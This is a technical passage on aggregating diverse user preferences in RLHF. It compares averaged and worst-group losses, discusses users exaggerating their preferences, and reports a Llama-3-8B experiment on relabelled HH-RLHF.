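An advantage of averaging the preference loss is that it limits each client's influence to its weight. If the 40 per cent lost 50 units from concise answers instead of 5, the mean choice probability would fall only from 0.574 to 0.572, while the mean utility difference would fall from −0.2 to −18.2. This insensitivity harms low-income students who need to hear about a grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. Suppose 1 per cent of clients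 always reward abusive answers and all the others reject them. Minimising the averaged loss gives a predicted preference for abuse of 0.01, whereas minimising the worst-group loss gives 0.5.

The limit also gives some protection against exaggeration. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voters under the Borda count can gain by misreporting their preferences, and a user with a slight preference can always click as if it were strong. Under averaging, the gain is never more than that user's weight. Under a rule based on individual log-odds, the gain from exaggerating would have no limit. A worst-group rule would reward groups that report high losses, which the server cannot check without seeing their data.

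The utilities in these examples also may not measure what matters. In the model, more consistent choices imply stronger preferences, and Gölz and colleagues assume that this link is the same for everyone. A careful user with little at stake can then seem to care more than a careless one with much at stake. The mean utility of −0.2 would be a poor guide if the 40 per cent chose more consistently but did not care more.

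Disagreement may do less harm in practice than the worst cases suggest. Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF, relabelled for three invented types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. An ordinary reward model, which ignored the types, agreed with the mean reward on 89.6 per cent of test pairs. The exact method, trained on unanimous labels, raised this to 93.9 per cent. The figures for DPO were 67.4 and 71.7 per cent, so most of its errors in this test had some cause other than how it combines preferences.
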